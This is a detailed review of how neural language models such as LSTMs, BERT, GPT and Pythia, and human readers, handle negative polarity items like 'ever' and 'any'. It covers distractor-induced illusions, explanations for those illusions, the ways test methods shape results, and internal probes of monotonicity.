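- an ordinary LSTM, which saw only the words
- a recurrent neural network grammar, which condenses each finished phrase into one vector
- an LSTM that predicts the words and the steps for building the tree as a single sequence, without condensing anything

Wilcox and colleagues used 27 sets of sentences in which the distractor is the object of the relative clause, as in "The senator that supported no measure has ever found support". All three networks showed a distractor effect for "ever". The researchers also counted how often "ever" was more probable after the real licensor than after the distractor. The grammar network got 85% of these comparisons right and the LSTM that predicts tree-building steps got 88%, a difference of about one sentence. Both were significantly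 better than the ordinary LSTM. Condensing phrases gave no advantage, so the improvement probably came from having to predict the structure.

But no network was significantly better than chance with "any", even though "any" occurs 727 times in the training text and "ever" only 123 times. Wilcox and colleagues suspect that free-choice uses, as in "I will eat anything fried", make "any" harder to learn. They conclude that trees help a network connect an NPI with its licensor but don't lead to a clean generalization about where the licensor has to be. Even in the networks that got 85% and 88% of the comparisons right, "ever" had lower surprisal with a distractor than with no negation.

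### A stricter criterion and more architectures

Hu and colleagues made four sets of NPI sentences, with "any" or "ever" and with the distractor as subject or object of the relative clause. A model passes an item only if the probabilities of the NPI in sentences A to D satisfy three conditions at once:

P_A > P_C, P_D > P_B and P_A > P_B

Four probabilities can be ordered in 24 ways, and 5 of these satisfy all three conditions, so a model that ordered them at random would pass about 21% of the items. (Hu and colleagues give the chance level as 5/32, or 16%.) A model that responds equally to every negative word fails, because nothing leads it to rank A above B. But none of the conditions compares B with C, so a model can pass even if the distractor makes the NPI much more probable, and the imaginary learner that is swayed by the distractor always passes.

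The study tested four kinds of neural network trained on 1 to 42 million words of news: an LSTM, an LSTM variant with a built-in bias towards hierarchical structure, a neural network grammar and a transformer with GPT-2's design. It also tested five existing models. Across all 34 sets of sentences, most of which concern other parts of grammar, the kind of network mattered more than the amount of text. The grammar network did better than the LSTM even though its perplexity was higher (70 against 57 after training on the most text).

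This advantage largely disappeared in Hu and colleagues' licensing category, which combines the four NPI sets with six sets on reflexive pronouns. Neither the kind of network nor the amount of text made much difference there. Most of the newly trained networks did badly, and so did the two LSTMs from the 2018 experiment. Two existing versions of GPT-2, trained on 40 gigabytes of web text, scored best.

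Hu and colleagues suggest that licensing is hard to learn because the licensed word is optional. A plural subject needs a plural verb, so every sentence gives a network some practice in agreement, but "no managers" doesn't need an "any" or "ever" later on, and most sentences with "no" don't have one. Wilcox and colleagues' networks with trees did well only on "ever" and only on the comparison of A with B. Hu and colleagues' licensing category also includes "any", the reflexive pronouns and the two further conditions, so the grammar network's poor results don't contradict those of Wilcox and colleagues.

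### Polarity illusions in people

People are not immune to the distractor either. In a speeded judgment experiment, a sentence appears on a screen one word at a time, at roughly three words per second, and the participant then has a few seconds to accept or reject it. Muller, de Dios Flores and colleagues, in *An environment-based account of negative polarity illusions*, used sentences like these:

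- No authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment.
- \*The authors that no critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment.
- \*The authors that the critics recommended have ever received acknowledgment.

People accept the second sentence less often than the first but more often than the third. In Muller and colleagues' experiments, the two bad sentences differed by about 27 percentage points. Other experiments have found smaller effects. Schwab (2022) took 6 to 10 points as a plausible range for a small to moderate illusion when she planned two German experiments in *Lexical variation in NPI illusions*.

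Drenhaus and colleagues first reported the illusion in 2005, for German. According to Schwab's review, researchers have since found it in English, Turkish and Korean. An unlicensed "ever" normally slows people down as they read, but a distractor reduces the slowdown. The distractor also affects the brain's electrical activity in English and Turkish speakers. The illusion often fades when people think about the sentence, although the Korean experiment found it even when people had no time limit for their judgments.

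The illusion also depends on how soon the NPI comes after the relative clause. Parker and Phillips found in 2016 that it disappeared when they put more words between the clause and the NPI. Muller and colleagues then added the same words either inside the relative clause or after it, which separates "no" from "ever" equally in both cases. Only the words after the clause removed the illusion. Position may also explain why Parker and Phillips found reliable illusions with "ever" but not with "any", since *Negative polarity illusions are robust with both ‘ever’ and ‘any’* reports that the two words behave alike when they are in the same position.

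The illusion also depends on the words. The table shows results from three groups of speeded judgment experiments. The German and Czech figures are differences in log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of acceptances to rejections), so they are not directly comparable with percentage points.

| Language | Distractor | NPI | Effect of the distractor |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | "no" | "ever" | about 27 percentage points |
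| English | "haven't", "did not" | "ever" | no illusion |
| German | *kein* ("no") | *jemals* ("ever") | 0.58 |
| German | *kein* ("no") | *so recht* ("really") | −0.09, no illusion |
| Czech | negated verb | *sebemenší* ("slightest") | 1.25 |
| Czech | *málokdy* ("rarely") | *sebemenší* ("slightest") | 0.26, not significant |

The German figures are from the second of Schwab's experiments, with 120 participants. The first, with 77, was inconclusive. For comparison, the contrast between good and bad sentences with *jemals* was 4.84, so the illusion is small even where it is reliable. Horovská and Lacina report the Czech experiments, with 67 and 97 participants, in *Strength doesn't matter but licensors do*. A negated verb also caused the illusion with a stronger version of the Czech NPI, "not even the slightest".

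### Explanations of the human illusion

Vasishth and colleagues proposed in 2008 that the illusion is a memory error. When readers reach "ever", they search their memory for a word that is negative and c-commands it. The "no" in the relative clause is negative but doesn't c-command "ever", and readers sometimes retrieve it on the strength of this partial match. The same mechanism may explain why people sometimes accept "The key to the cabinets are", in which "cabinets" is plural but isn't the subject. Xiang, Grove and Giannakidou (2013), in *Dependency-dependent interference*, argue that the two errors only look alike, because licensing an NPI involves very different linguistic representations from agreement. The memory explanation predicts that "haven't" will cause the illusion in English, since it is just as negative as "no", and that words added inside the relative clause will weaken the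 illusion as much as words added after it.

Xiang and colleagues' alternative relies on inference. A description such as "the lawyer that no client trusted" invites a contrast with other lawyers. If a reader infers that the lawyers that clients did trust have not won a case, that negative statement would license "ever". This is a version of Linebarger's theory of licensing and, like that theory, it needs a limit on which inferences count.

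In *Negative Polarity Item (NPI) Illusion Is a Quantification Phenomenon*, Orth, Yoshida and Sloggett (2021) attribute the illusion to quantifier scope. In their account, "ever" prompts the reader to reconsider the scope of any earlier quantifier. The reader briefly lets "no critics" take scope over the whole sentence, which would license "ever", and then rejects this reading because English grammar doesn't allow it. "Haven't" isn't a quantifier, so it causes no illusion.

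Muller and colleagues tested this by asking people what they had understood. Of the sentences they accepted, people interpreted about 8% as negative overall when there was a misplaced "no" but no NPI, compared with about 1% without "no". This increase is far too small to produce an illusion of 27 points. However, if "ever" prompts the reanalysis, as in Schwab's description of the account, there is no reason to expect reanalysis in sentences without "ever". In the illusion sentences themselves, people gave a negative interpretation more than 75% of the time, as the scope account predicts.

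This figure also fits a noisy-channel explanation, in which readers allow for errors in what they hear, read or remember. They estimate the intended sentence by combining how likely someone is to say it with how likely an error is to turn it into the one they perceived:

P(intended | perceived) ∝ P(intended) × P(perceived | intended)

Exchanging "no" and "the" turns "The authors that no critics recommended have ever" into "No authors that the critics recommended have ever", which is a grammatical way to begin a sentence, so a reader could treat the exchange as a slip. Zhang and Gibson (2026), in *Noisy memory encoding explains negative polarity illusions*, attribute the error to the reader's noisy memory of the sentence. Sentences with "haven't" are again a difficulty, because moving "n't" from "haven't recommended" to the next "have" also gives a grammatical sentence. The explanation therefore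 needs a reason why people misplace "no" more easily than "n't".

Another possibility is shallow processing. A reader in a hurry may notice that the sentence contains a negation and not check where it is. This is the simplest explanation, but Schwab points out that it wrongly predicts an illusion with English "haven't".

Muller and colleagues attribute the illusion to the whole relative clause. If "ever" comes soon after a negative clause, the reader may still have that clause in mind and interpret "ever" as part of it. They think "no" is more effective than "haven't" at causing the illusion because "no critics recommended" brings to mind a scale (no critics, some critics, many critics), whereas "the critics haven't recommended" only divides authors into two groups. Schwab's results support the idea that scales matter. *Jemals*, like "ever", strengthens a negative statement, while *so recht*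 weakens it, much as "all that" does in "She isn't all that happy". If the illusion arises because a strong negative clause resembles the kind of context that a strengthening NPI needs, it should occur with *jemals* and not with *so recht*.

The Czech results are the opposite of what the scope and scale explanations predict. A negated verb causes the illusion, and "rarely", which is both a quantifier and part of a scale, does not. Horovská and Lacina suggest that a negative feature can spread up from the relative clause into the rest of the sentence, and that this happens in Czech because Czech places negation higher in the clause than English does. The result for the negated verb is strong, but the result for "rarely" is less so, because with a standard error of 0.24 the effect could be as large as about 0.7. Because English and Czech differ, an explanation based only on the meaning of the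 distractor is unlikely to be right for both languages.

### The distractor effect in BERT and GPT models

Shin, Yi and Song (2023), in *Investigating a neural language model's replicability of psycholinguistic experiments*, gave BERT 150 sets of three sentences from a study of the illusion in people, with "ever" masked. The mean surprisal of "ever" was 1.30 when "no" was in a position that licenses it, 10.6 when "no" was in the wrong position, and 12.2 without "no".

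BERT resembles the imaginary learner that follows the rule but is somewhat swayed by the distractor. The distractor closes about 15% of the gap between no licensor and a real one. If the figures are in bits, the distractor makes "ever" about three times as probable as it is with no licensor, and a real licensor makes it about 600 times as probable as the distractor does. Shin and colleagues call BERT's behaviour very close to that of humans. BERT and people do rank the three sentences in the same order, but slightly raising the probability of "ever" differs from sometimes accepting a bad sentence and sometimes rejecting it, as a person does. BERT also sees the words after the mask, which a person who has just reached "ever" has not yet read.

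In a second experiment, Shin and colleagues removed the relative clause and varied the first word, as in "Few scandals have ever generated a large public outcry". The surprisal of "ever" was 0.72 after "no", 1.53 after "few", 1.33 after "only" and 11.9 after "the". BERT therefore accepts licensors that don't look negative. When they masked the first word instead, "no" had the lowest surprisal (0.93), followed by "few" (2.95), "only" (7.42) and "the" (9.53). They connect this order with theories in which licensors differ in strength. But "no", "few" and "only" also differ in how often they begin a sentence, and the researchers didn't test the same sentences without "ever" to measure that.

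*Can Language Models Be Tricked by Language Illusions?* (Zhang, Gibson and Davis, 2023) compares BERT, RoBERTa (a later model of the same type), GPT-2 and GPT-3 on 32 sets of sentences from Orth and colleagues. The basic illusion sentence is "The hunter who no villager believed to be trustworthy will ever shoot a bear". Other versions have "never", "didn't" or "did not" in the relative clause, none of which caused an illusion in Orth and colleagues' participants. The table shows which models preferred the sentence with a negation in the relative clause to one without any negation.

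| Distractor | People | Models, by surprisal of "ever" | Models, by perplexity of the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| "no" | illusion | all four | none |
| "never" | no illusion | all four | RoBERTa |
| "didn't" | no illusion | none | all four |
| "did not" | no illusion | none | RoBERTa and GPT-2 |

Zhang and colleagues were surprised that the two measures disagreed so sharply, and concluded that models are more easily tricked than people. The perplexity results are poor evidence for this, because perplexity depends on every word in the sentence. "Who no villager believed" is an unusual phrase, which raises the perplexity of the basic illusion sentence whatever probability the model gives "ever". The sentence with "didn't" begins "The hunter who didn't believe the villager", while the one without negation begins "The hunter who the villager believed". Relative clauses like the first are much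 more common in English, so the lower perplexity of the sentence with "didn't" may have nothing to do with NPIs.

Measured by surprisal, the models' results matched people's on three of the four distractors. The exception was "never", which made "ever" more probable in all four models but didn't mislead people. If the models had merely learned to expect "ever" after negative words, "didn't" and "did not" should have made it more probable too. The distractor effect of "no" was again modest, roughly 10% to 30% of the effect of a real licensor.

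### From the Pythia models to human mechanisms

The surprisal of "ever" has a weakness of its own. After an unusual phrase, a model may be less certain about what comes next and spread its probability over more words. "Ever" could then become more probable along with hundreds of others, although the model doesn't specifically expect an NPI. Paape (2026), in *What can LLMs tell us about the mechanisms behind polarity illusions*, therefore used a measure that considers whole continuations. The models were from the Pythia family, which researchers built for comparisons of this kind. All of them learned from the same text, and Paape's ranged from 160 million to 12 billion parameters. The method has four steps:

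1. Give the model the start of a sentence, such as "The shareholders that no executives misled have".
2. Search for the 50 most probable continuations of three tokens.
3. Sort them into those that contain an NPI without a licensor of its own and those that don't.
4. Add up the probabilities in each group and subtract the logarithm of the second sum from that of the first.

Suppose that in a sentence with a misplaced "no", the continuations with an NPI have a total probability of 0.06 and the others have a total of 0.24. The score is ln 0.06 − ln 0.24 = −1.39. If the totals without any "no" are 0.02 and 0.28, the score is −2.64. The misplaced "no" therefore raises the score by 1.25, which would count as an illusion.

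With 72 such beginnings, the smallest model produced more NPIs after the misplaced "no" than after a real licensor, presumably because the misplaced one is closer. People never show this pattern. In the next larger model, the real licensor had a stronger effect than the misplaced "no", which still had some. The illusion weakened as the models grew, and the 12-billion-parameter model didn't show it.

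The effect of training was less simple. Paape followed the 1.4-billion-parameter model through training and found that NPIs after the misplaced "no" peaked early, at around step 1,000. By step 10,000 the real licensor was more effective and the illusion had gone, but it later returned in the form seen in people.

Paape also tested "No detail is too small to be missed", which psychologists call a depth-charge illusion. People nearly always take it to mean that one shouldn't miss any detail, however small. But "too small to be noticed" makes sense and "too small to be missed" does not, even with "no" in front. Paape gave the models "No detail is too small to be" and compared the probability they assigned to verbs like "missed" and verbs like "noticed". Small models gave more probability to verbs like "noticed", which fit the literal meaning. Larger models shifted towards "missed", though even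 the largest was less susceptible to the illusion than people are. Larger models also gave more negative continuations to "This detail is not too small to be", where people would expect "noticed", so part of the shift may come from a general problem with "not" and "too".

Paape argues that both illusions can be explained in people without assuming that they reason about what a speaker meant to say, because next-word predictors can't reason this way and still show both illusions. Paape prefers an explanation in which similar constructions interfere with each other. "No detail is too small to be missed" may also have become a fixed expression with its own meaning, which larger models are better able to learn. That would explain why this illusion grows with model size while the NPI illusion shrinks.

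A reader may be able to do noisy-channel inference without reasoning about speakers, because the formula only describes a calculation with probabilities. Ordinary text contains slips, so a model that learns to predict what follows them could learn to treat a misplaced "no" as a probable error. This would be an approximate form of noisy-channel inference.

A second objection concerns the 12-billion-parameter model, the largest one, in which the illusion disappears. People who fall for the NPI illusion know the rule, since they usually reject the sentence when they have time. The small models may not have learned it well enough. If so, the illusion has different causes in people and in models, and its disappearance in the largest model is evidence that knowing the rule is enough to prevent the illusion in a transformer but not in a person in a hurry. The memory explanations would predict this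 difference, because a transformer has direct access to every earlier word and never has to reconstruct a sentence from a fading memory.

The measure could also miss a weak illusion, because it counts an NPI only if it is among the 50 most probable continuations. In BERT, a distractor tripled the probability of "ever" to about 1 in 1,500, if its surprisal was in bits, which would probably still leave it outside the top 50. The largest Pythia model may therefore have a distractor effect like BERT's, too small to make NPIs likely continuations.

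Paape acknowledges that similar behaviour doesn't imply similar mechanisms, and that other families of transformers might give different results. A more direct comparison would test models under the conditions that produce or remove the illusion in people. Zhang and colleagues varied the distractor, and their models already differ from people when it is "never". Neither they nor Paape tested the effect of adding words after the relative clause, which removes the illusion in people. If a model's distractor effect persisted when those words were added, or weakened just as much when they were inside the clause, it would probably have a different cause from the human illusion.

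## Five tests of BERT and the effect of the test method

Zhang and colleagues got opposite results from the same models and sentences when they switched from surprisal to perplexity. Warstadt and colleagues had already studied this kind of disagreement in BERT in 2019. They built one set of NPI sentences and used it in five different tests of the model.

### The sentences

A program generated the collection's 136,000 sentences from templates. The NPI is always "any" or "ever", and there are nine licensing environments. To check the labels, Warstadt and colleagues had 20 English speakers rate each of 500 sentences from 1 to 6. The table gives an acceptable example for each environment and the percentage of sentences that most raters accepted (rated 4 or higher).

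| Environment | Acceptable example | "Acceptable" sentences accepted | "Unacceptable" sentences accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embedded questions | The boys wonder whether the doctors went to any art galleries. | 98 | 8 |
| Simple questions | Has the guy worked with any teenagers? | 96 | 33 |
| "No" | No customers thought that any dancers bought the dish. | 90 | 11 |
| "Only" | Only the children have known any dancers. | 90 | 6 |
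| Conditionals | If the pedestrian passes any schools, the senator will talk to the adults. | 88 | 38 |
| "Not" | These drivers have not thought that any customers have lied. | 80 | 28 |
| Superlatives | The teenagers approach the nicest actress that any customers had criticized. | 75 | 8 |
| Adverbs | The guests who rarely love any actors had left libraries. | 70 | 8 |
| Quantifiers | Every actress who was talking about any high schools criticizes the children. | 55 | 4 |

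In eight of the environments, the sentences come in groups of eight, one for each combination of three features: whether there is a licensor, whether there is an NPI, and whether the NPI is in the licensor's scope. If the licensor or the NPI is absent, a similar word takes its place. For example, "that" replaces "whether", and "often" replaces "ever".

| Licensor | NPI | In scope | Sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
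| yes | yes | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
| yes | yes | no | \*Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | yes | Those boys wonder whether the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| yes | no | no | Those boys often wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | yes | yes | \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery. |
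| no | yes | no | \*Those boys ever say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | yes | Those boys say that the doctors often went to an art gallery. |
| no | no | no | Those boys often say that the doctors went to an art gallery. |

Two sentences form a minimal pair if they differ in one feature and only one of them is acceptable. Except for simple questions, each group contains five such pairs. Three differ in the NPI, and the unacceptable sentence in each is the one with "ever". One pair differs in the licensor ("whether" or "that" before "the doctors ever went"), and one differs in scope ("ever" after or before "whether"). Simple questions have no scope contrast, because the question covers the whole sentence, so their groups have only four sentences and two pairs.

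The five tests differ in how much extra training BERT gets and in what counts as a correct answer.

| Test | Extra training | Correct if |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability classifier | BERT and a classifier, on labelled sentences | the classifier labels the sentence correctly |
| Absolute pairs | the same | the classifier labels both sentences of a pair correctly |
| Gradient pairs | the same | the good sentence gets the higher score |
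| Cloze test | none | the word from the good sentence is more probable at the mask |
| Probe | a small classifier only, with BERT's weights fixed | the probe detects the licensor, the NPI or the scope relation |

### The acceptability classifier

In the first test, a classifier labels each sentence acceptable or unacceptable from the vector that BERT computes for a marker at the start of the sentence. As a baseline, Warstadt and colleagues trained a classifier on GloVe word vectors. They combined the vectors by taking the largest value in each dimension across the words of the sentence, which discards word order.

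They scored the labels with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect labels and 0 for labels unrelated to the right ones:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of acceptable sentences that the classifier accepts, and FN is the number of acceptable sentences that it rejects. TN is the number of unacceptable sentences that it rejects, and FP is the number of unacceptable sentences that it accepts.

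A classifier can get a moderately high correlation without any information about licensing. If it rejects every sentence with an NPI and accepts all the others, its only mistake in the group of eight above is to reject the first sentence, so its correlation is (4 × 3 − 0 × 1) / √(4 × 5 × 3 × 4) = 0.77.

When Warstadt and colleagues trained and tested BERT on the same environment, its correlation score was 1.0 for all nine environments. It evidently learned the labels easily from 10,000 sentences of the same kind. In a more informative version of the test, they trained BERT on eight environments and tested it on the ninth. Its scores then fell in every environment, but stayed above 0.9 for conditionals and "not". The score for simple questions was only 0.58.

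In a group of four, the imaginary classifier that rejects every NPI would score (2 × 1 − 0 × 1) / √(2 × 3 × 1 × 2), also 0.58. Other combinations of errors could produce the same figure, but this one is plausible. In the other eight environments, a word such as "if", "rarely" or "nicest" signals the licensor. The question "Has the guy worked with any teenagers?" has the same words as the bad "\*The guy has worked with any teenagers", so a classifier that had learned to look for licensing words would find none in either and reject both.

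Warstadt and colleagues also trained the classifier on CoLA, a collection of over 10,000 example sentences from linguistics publications. This version did worse on most of the generated environments than the classifiers trained on generated sentences. But it did better on 104 sentences from Wilcox and colleagues' experiment, in some of which an NPI follows a licensor but is outside its scope. The classifiers with perfect scores had therefore learned something that depended partly on the templates.

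Training BERT to label inferences or assign supertags beforehand did not clearly help. Syntax trees did help Wilcox and colleagues' networks, but those were recurrent networks trained on far less text.

### Absolute and gradient pairs

The next two tests use the same classifiers on minimal pairs. Suppose that a classifier accepts any sentence with a score above 0.5 and gives the following scores (the numbers are invented):

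- Those boys wonder whether the doctors ever went to an art gallery: 0.40
- \*Those boys say that the doctors ever went to an art gallery: 0.15
- \*Those boys ever wonder whether the doctors went to an art gallery: 0.10

The classifier rejects all three sentences, including the good one, so it fails both the licensor pair and the scope pair in the absolute test. It passes both in the gradient test because the good sentence's score, 0.40, is the highest of the three. A classifier can't pass a pair in the absolute test and fail it in the gradient test, since it must give the good sentence a higher score to accept it and reject the bad one.

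BERT was nearly perfect on the gradient test for all three kinds of pair and almost all environments. On the absolute test, it was nearly perfect on the NPI pairs but did worse on the licensor and scope pairs. The word-vector baseline was also nearly perfect on the NPI pairs in both tests, which isn't surprising, since a classifier that rejects every sentence with an NPI gets all of these pairs right.

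The gradient test is easier because the licensor only has to change the classifier's score in the right direction. In the absolute test, the change also has to be large enough to move the score past a fixed threshold, from a starting point that depends on the rest of the sentence. An unfamiliar licensor may raise the score of a sentence with "ever" without raising it enough. Warstadt and colleagues conclude that BERT has systematic knowledge of licensing, but not the all-or-nothing kind that generative grammar attributes to people. They also note that the gradient test hides real differences between environments, because nearly all its results are close to the maximum. The usual comparison of two sentences' probabilities is also a gradient test.

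### The cloze test

The cloze test uses BERT without any training on labelled sentences. It includes only pairs of sentences that differ in a single token, so it omits the scope pairs. The test masks that token, and BERT has to give the right word a higher probability than the wrong one.

BERT's accuracy on the NPI pairs ranged from 0.76 to 0.93, depending on the environment. Because the NPI is always the wrong choice in these pairs, BERT could get many right just by giving "often" a higher probability than "ever" in general. The licensor pairs are more revealing, because BERT has to use a visible "any" or "ever" to choose between, say, "every" and "some". On these pairs, it did very well with conditionals, "not" and "only", but badly with quantifiers and superlatives.

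Word frequency may again partly explain the results with quantifiers. The replacements for "every" include "some" and "many", which BERT might prefer in the same position even if the sentence had no NPI.

The result also depends on which alternatives the test includes. *Refining Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models* (Newman, Ang and colleagues, 2021) measured this for subject-verb agreement by replacing the usual handful of verbs with about a thousand. For verbs in an embedded clause, one version of BERT scored 0.89 with the usual verbs, 0.67 when all the verbs in the larger set counted equally, and 0.92 when each was weighted by the probability BERT gave it. So BERT would usually write the correct form, but it often preferred the wrong form of verbs it was unlikely to use. A similar test for NPIs would compare "ever" with every adverb that fits the sentence.

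### The probe and the word-vector baseline

For the fifth test, Warstadt and colleagues fixed BERT's weights and trained small classifiers, called probes, to detect each of the three features separately. No single feature determines whether a sentence is acceptable, so a probe can detect its feature even if BERT doesn't combine the three.

Without any training on acceptability, BERT detected licensors almost perfectly but was inconsistent on scope. The scope probe improved after BERT was trained on NPI sentences. When the researchers left one environment out of that training, the probes performed worst on superlatives, quantifiers and adverbs.

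The word-vector baseline was also nearly perfect at detecting licensors, although it has no access to word order. GloVe vectors come from counts of which words occur near each other, so licensors must have something in common in those counts. Warstadt and colleagues think the most likely common feature is that licensors occur near NPIs, and that BERT may recognize them in the same way. This explanation is needed only for licensors that are new to the probe, since it can memorize the others. If it is right, a network could put "if", "rarely" and "only" into one class without representing how they affect entailment. A probe for the direction of entailment would test more directly whether the network represents that effect.

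Scope can't be determined from a list of words, and BERT did better than the baseline on it. But this is weak evidence that BERT uses sentence structure. In the scope pair above, the bad sentence has "ever" before "whether", so a network that had learned only that the licensor comes first would get the pair right.

### How much of the difficulty lay in the items

Quantifiers, the environment with the lowest human ratings, were also difficult for BERT. Most raters accepted only 55% of the supposedly acceptable quantifier sentences. Only one in five of these sentences contains an NPI. If Warstadt and colleagues sampled the sentence types about equally, as they intended, rejecting every sentence with an NPI would account for only about 20 of the 45 percentage points of rejected sentences. The raters must also have rejected many sentences without an NPI, perhaps because of clumsy wording such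 as "Every actress who was talking about the high schools criticizes the children".

The probes struggled in the same three environments that had the lowest acceptance (quantifiers, adverbs and superlatives). This suggests that strange sentences were part of the problem, though each percentage comes from only a few dozen sentences. Strangeness is less likely to explain the cloze results, because both sentences in a pair are about equally strange. It also didn't prevent BERT from learning the labels perfectly when it trained on quantifier sentences.

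The opposite problem affects the conditionals, where raters accepted 38% of the sentences labeled unacceptable. Warstadt and colleagues attribute many of these acceptances to the free-choice reading of "any", as in "The senator will talk to any adults". Individual ratings matched the labels 87.3% of the time for sentences with "ever" and 78.3% for those with "any". BERT's correlation of over 0.9 on conditionals therefore shows that it agreed with the templates, sometimes against the judgment of English speakers.

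Template pairs in later benchmarks have similar flaws, and developers may be tempted to use language models to find them. *LLM Validation Makes Minimal-Pair Benchmarks Easier for Language Models* (2026) tests this approach on 348 BLiMP pairs, each with about 20 human judgments. One would expect the effect in the title if the validating models tend to reject the pairs that other language models get wrong.

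### Asking for judgments in words

BERT needed thousands of labelled examples before it could label a sentence acceptable or unacceptable, but a chatbot can answer directly when asked whether a sentence is acceptable. In *Systematic testing of three Language Models reveals low language accuracy*, Dentella, Günther and Leivada (2023) asked ChatGPT and two versions of GPT-3, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, "Is the following sentence grammatically correct in English?" They used 80 sentences, ten for each of eight phenomena, and asked about each sentence ten times. Half of the sentences were grammatical.

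The models were right 57.2% of the time and answered "yes" 74.7% of the time, so they accepted about 82% of the grammatical sentences and two thirds of the ungrammatical ones. They were no better than chance on the ungrammatical NPI sentences, or on those for any other phenomenon except agreement errors of the "key to the cabinets" kind. On average, 1.84 out of ten answers to the same sentence differed from the models' usual answer. The 80 human participants, ten for each phenomenon, were much better at rejecting the ungrammatical sentences and judged them more consistently. However, the test had only five ungrammatical NPI sentences, so the NPI result is weak evidence about licensing in general.

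Hu, Mahowald and colleagues (2024) reanalysed the same material in *Language models align with human judgments on key grammatical constructions*. For each of the 80 sentences, they wrote a counterpart that differed only in the grammatical feature being tested, and compared the probabilities the models assigned to the two. The models now scored at or near 100% on every phenomenon, including NPIs, except sentences with several clauses nested inside each other. People were right about those only 47.1% of the time. The differences in surprisal also predicted which sentences people had accepted, with correlations of −0.74 and −0.67 for the two GPT-3 models.

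The reply also pointed out that Dentella and colleagues had let the models answer freely but had made people choose between two keys. When the models received the same instructions as people, the bias towards "yes" disappeared in every model except text-davinci-002. The two GPT-3 models still did little better than chance, while GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 did better than the human participants. The sentences were already online by then, so the newer models may have seen them.

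In *Reply to Hu et al*, Leivada, Günther and Dentella (2024) objected that people had judged one sentence at a time. They looked for the probability threshold that best separated grammatical from ungrammatical sentences, but even that threshold classified only 60% of the sentences correctly for text-davinci-002 and 58% for text-davinci-003.

These figures are almost the same as the models' scores when they answered in words, 59% and 56%. Judging single sentences gave poor results with both methods, while comparing probabilities within pairs gave excellent results. The dispute is therefore at least as much about absolute versus gradient tests as about words versus probabilities. In later work on string probability, Hu and colleagues found that the log probabilities of the two sentences in a pair are strongly correlated, and that the correlation is weaker when the sentences differ more in meaning.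 This fits their argument that a comparison within a pair can succeed where a threshold fails.

### Prompts and probabilities in newer models

Hu and Levy (2023), in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*, found that asking a model for a judgment in words generally gave worse results than measuring its probabilities directly. They concluded that failing a prompted test doesn't prove that a model lacks the grammatical knowledge. *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* (2024) attributes part of the problem to the extra demands of answering a question, which are harder for small models to meet.

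In the newest models, the advantage can be reversed. *FreqBLiMP* (White and Arase, 2026) regenerated all 67 BLiMP sets with a larger vocabulary and scored each pair in three ways. The first compares the plain probabilities of the two sentences. The second does the same after putting the words "The following sentence is grammatically acceptable" before each sentence, which raised average accuracy from 76.8% to 79.7% for models without further training as assistants. The third asks about each sentence separately and compares the probabilities of the answer "yes". The table gives accuracy in per cent over all the sets for the plain probabilities and the "yes" answers.

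| Model | Sentence probability | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4, small | 77.3 | 52.9 |
| Gemma 4, 31 billion weights | 77.4 | 81.1 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 58.9 | 88.3 |
| Llama 3.1, 70 billion weights | 75.3 | 82.7 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 76.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen2.5, 72 billion weights | 76.6 | 85.9 |
| The same, instruction-tuned | 75.2 | 87.2 |

Instruction tuning is further training that turns a next-word predictor into an assistant. The tuned Gemma 4 has the highest score in the table when it answers questions, although its sentence probabilities alone would suggest that tuning had destroyed much of its grammar. White and Arase suggest that the probability a tuned model assigns to a bare sentence partly reflects its bias toward dialogue format. The small Gemma model has the opposite problem, since its "yes" and "no" answers alone would suggest that it had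 learned almost nothing.

These high scores don't contradict Dentella and colleagues' finding, because White and Arase's question is a gradient test. A model that answered "yes" to every sentence could still pass, as long as "yes" was slightly more probable for the good sentence than for the bad one.

In *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability in Large Language Models*, Chen and Jumelet (2026) found a similar split between model families for agreement in 101 languages. When they showed each model both sentences and asked which was correct, the assistant version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights scored 57.3%, compared with 79.2% by probability. Gemma 4 did better when asked, scoring 82.3% compared with 76.1% by probability. Both scores were below the 85.6% that Gemma 4 had achieved by probability before its assistant training.

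Developers of closed models often don't release probabilities, so researchers have to ask the models questions in words. *Explain-then-Process* (2025) shows the model both sentences of a pair, because preliminary tests with single sentences had again produced too many "yes" answers. It also averages over different orders, in case the model favours whichever sentence comes first. Comparing pairs removes the bias towards "yes" from the score, but a model that passes might still answer "yes" when shown only "\*Mary has eaten any cookies".

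## Probes and interventions inside the network

A model can pass most minimal pairs either by representing one general property that licensors share, as the entailment account proposes, or by storing a separate association for each licensor. To find out which it does, researchers have examined the networks' internal states. Some train probes to read information from a state. Others intervene, changing part of a state to see whether the output changes.

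### A probe for the direction of entailment

Linguists call the direction of entailment monotonicity. Jumelet, Denić and colleagues (2021), in *Language Models Use Monotonicity to Assess NPI Licensing*, tested whether an LSTM represents it. They trained five LSTMs with the design and Wikipedia text of the 2018 studies, and ran them on sentences from the nine environments that Warstadt and colleagues had built for BERT. Each sentence with a licensor, such as "A lady rarely ever …", has a counterpart without one, such as "\*A lady sometimes ever …". The probe, a linear classifier, receives only the hidden state just before the NPI (here, after "rarely" or "sometimes") and classifies the context as downward-entailing or upward-entailing.

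A probe trained on all nine environments was 97% accurate. But a linear classifier can use one cue for "rarely" and an unrelated cue for "if", so the LSTM could still represent all nine separately. Jumelet and colleagues therefore held out each environment in turn and trained the probe on the other eight. Accuracy on the held-out environment stayed above 90% for five of the nine, so the LSTM's representation of each of those five must share something with its representations of other environments.

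The state just before "ever" is also the state from which the LSTM predicts "ever", so the probe may have learned only to detect that an NPI is likely to come next. To rule this out, Jumelet and colleagues deleted every sentence containing any of 40 NPIs, including "any" and "ever", from the training text (about 75,000 of 3 million sentences) and trained five new LSTMs on the rest. For these networks, a probe trained on all nine environments still got 95% right.

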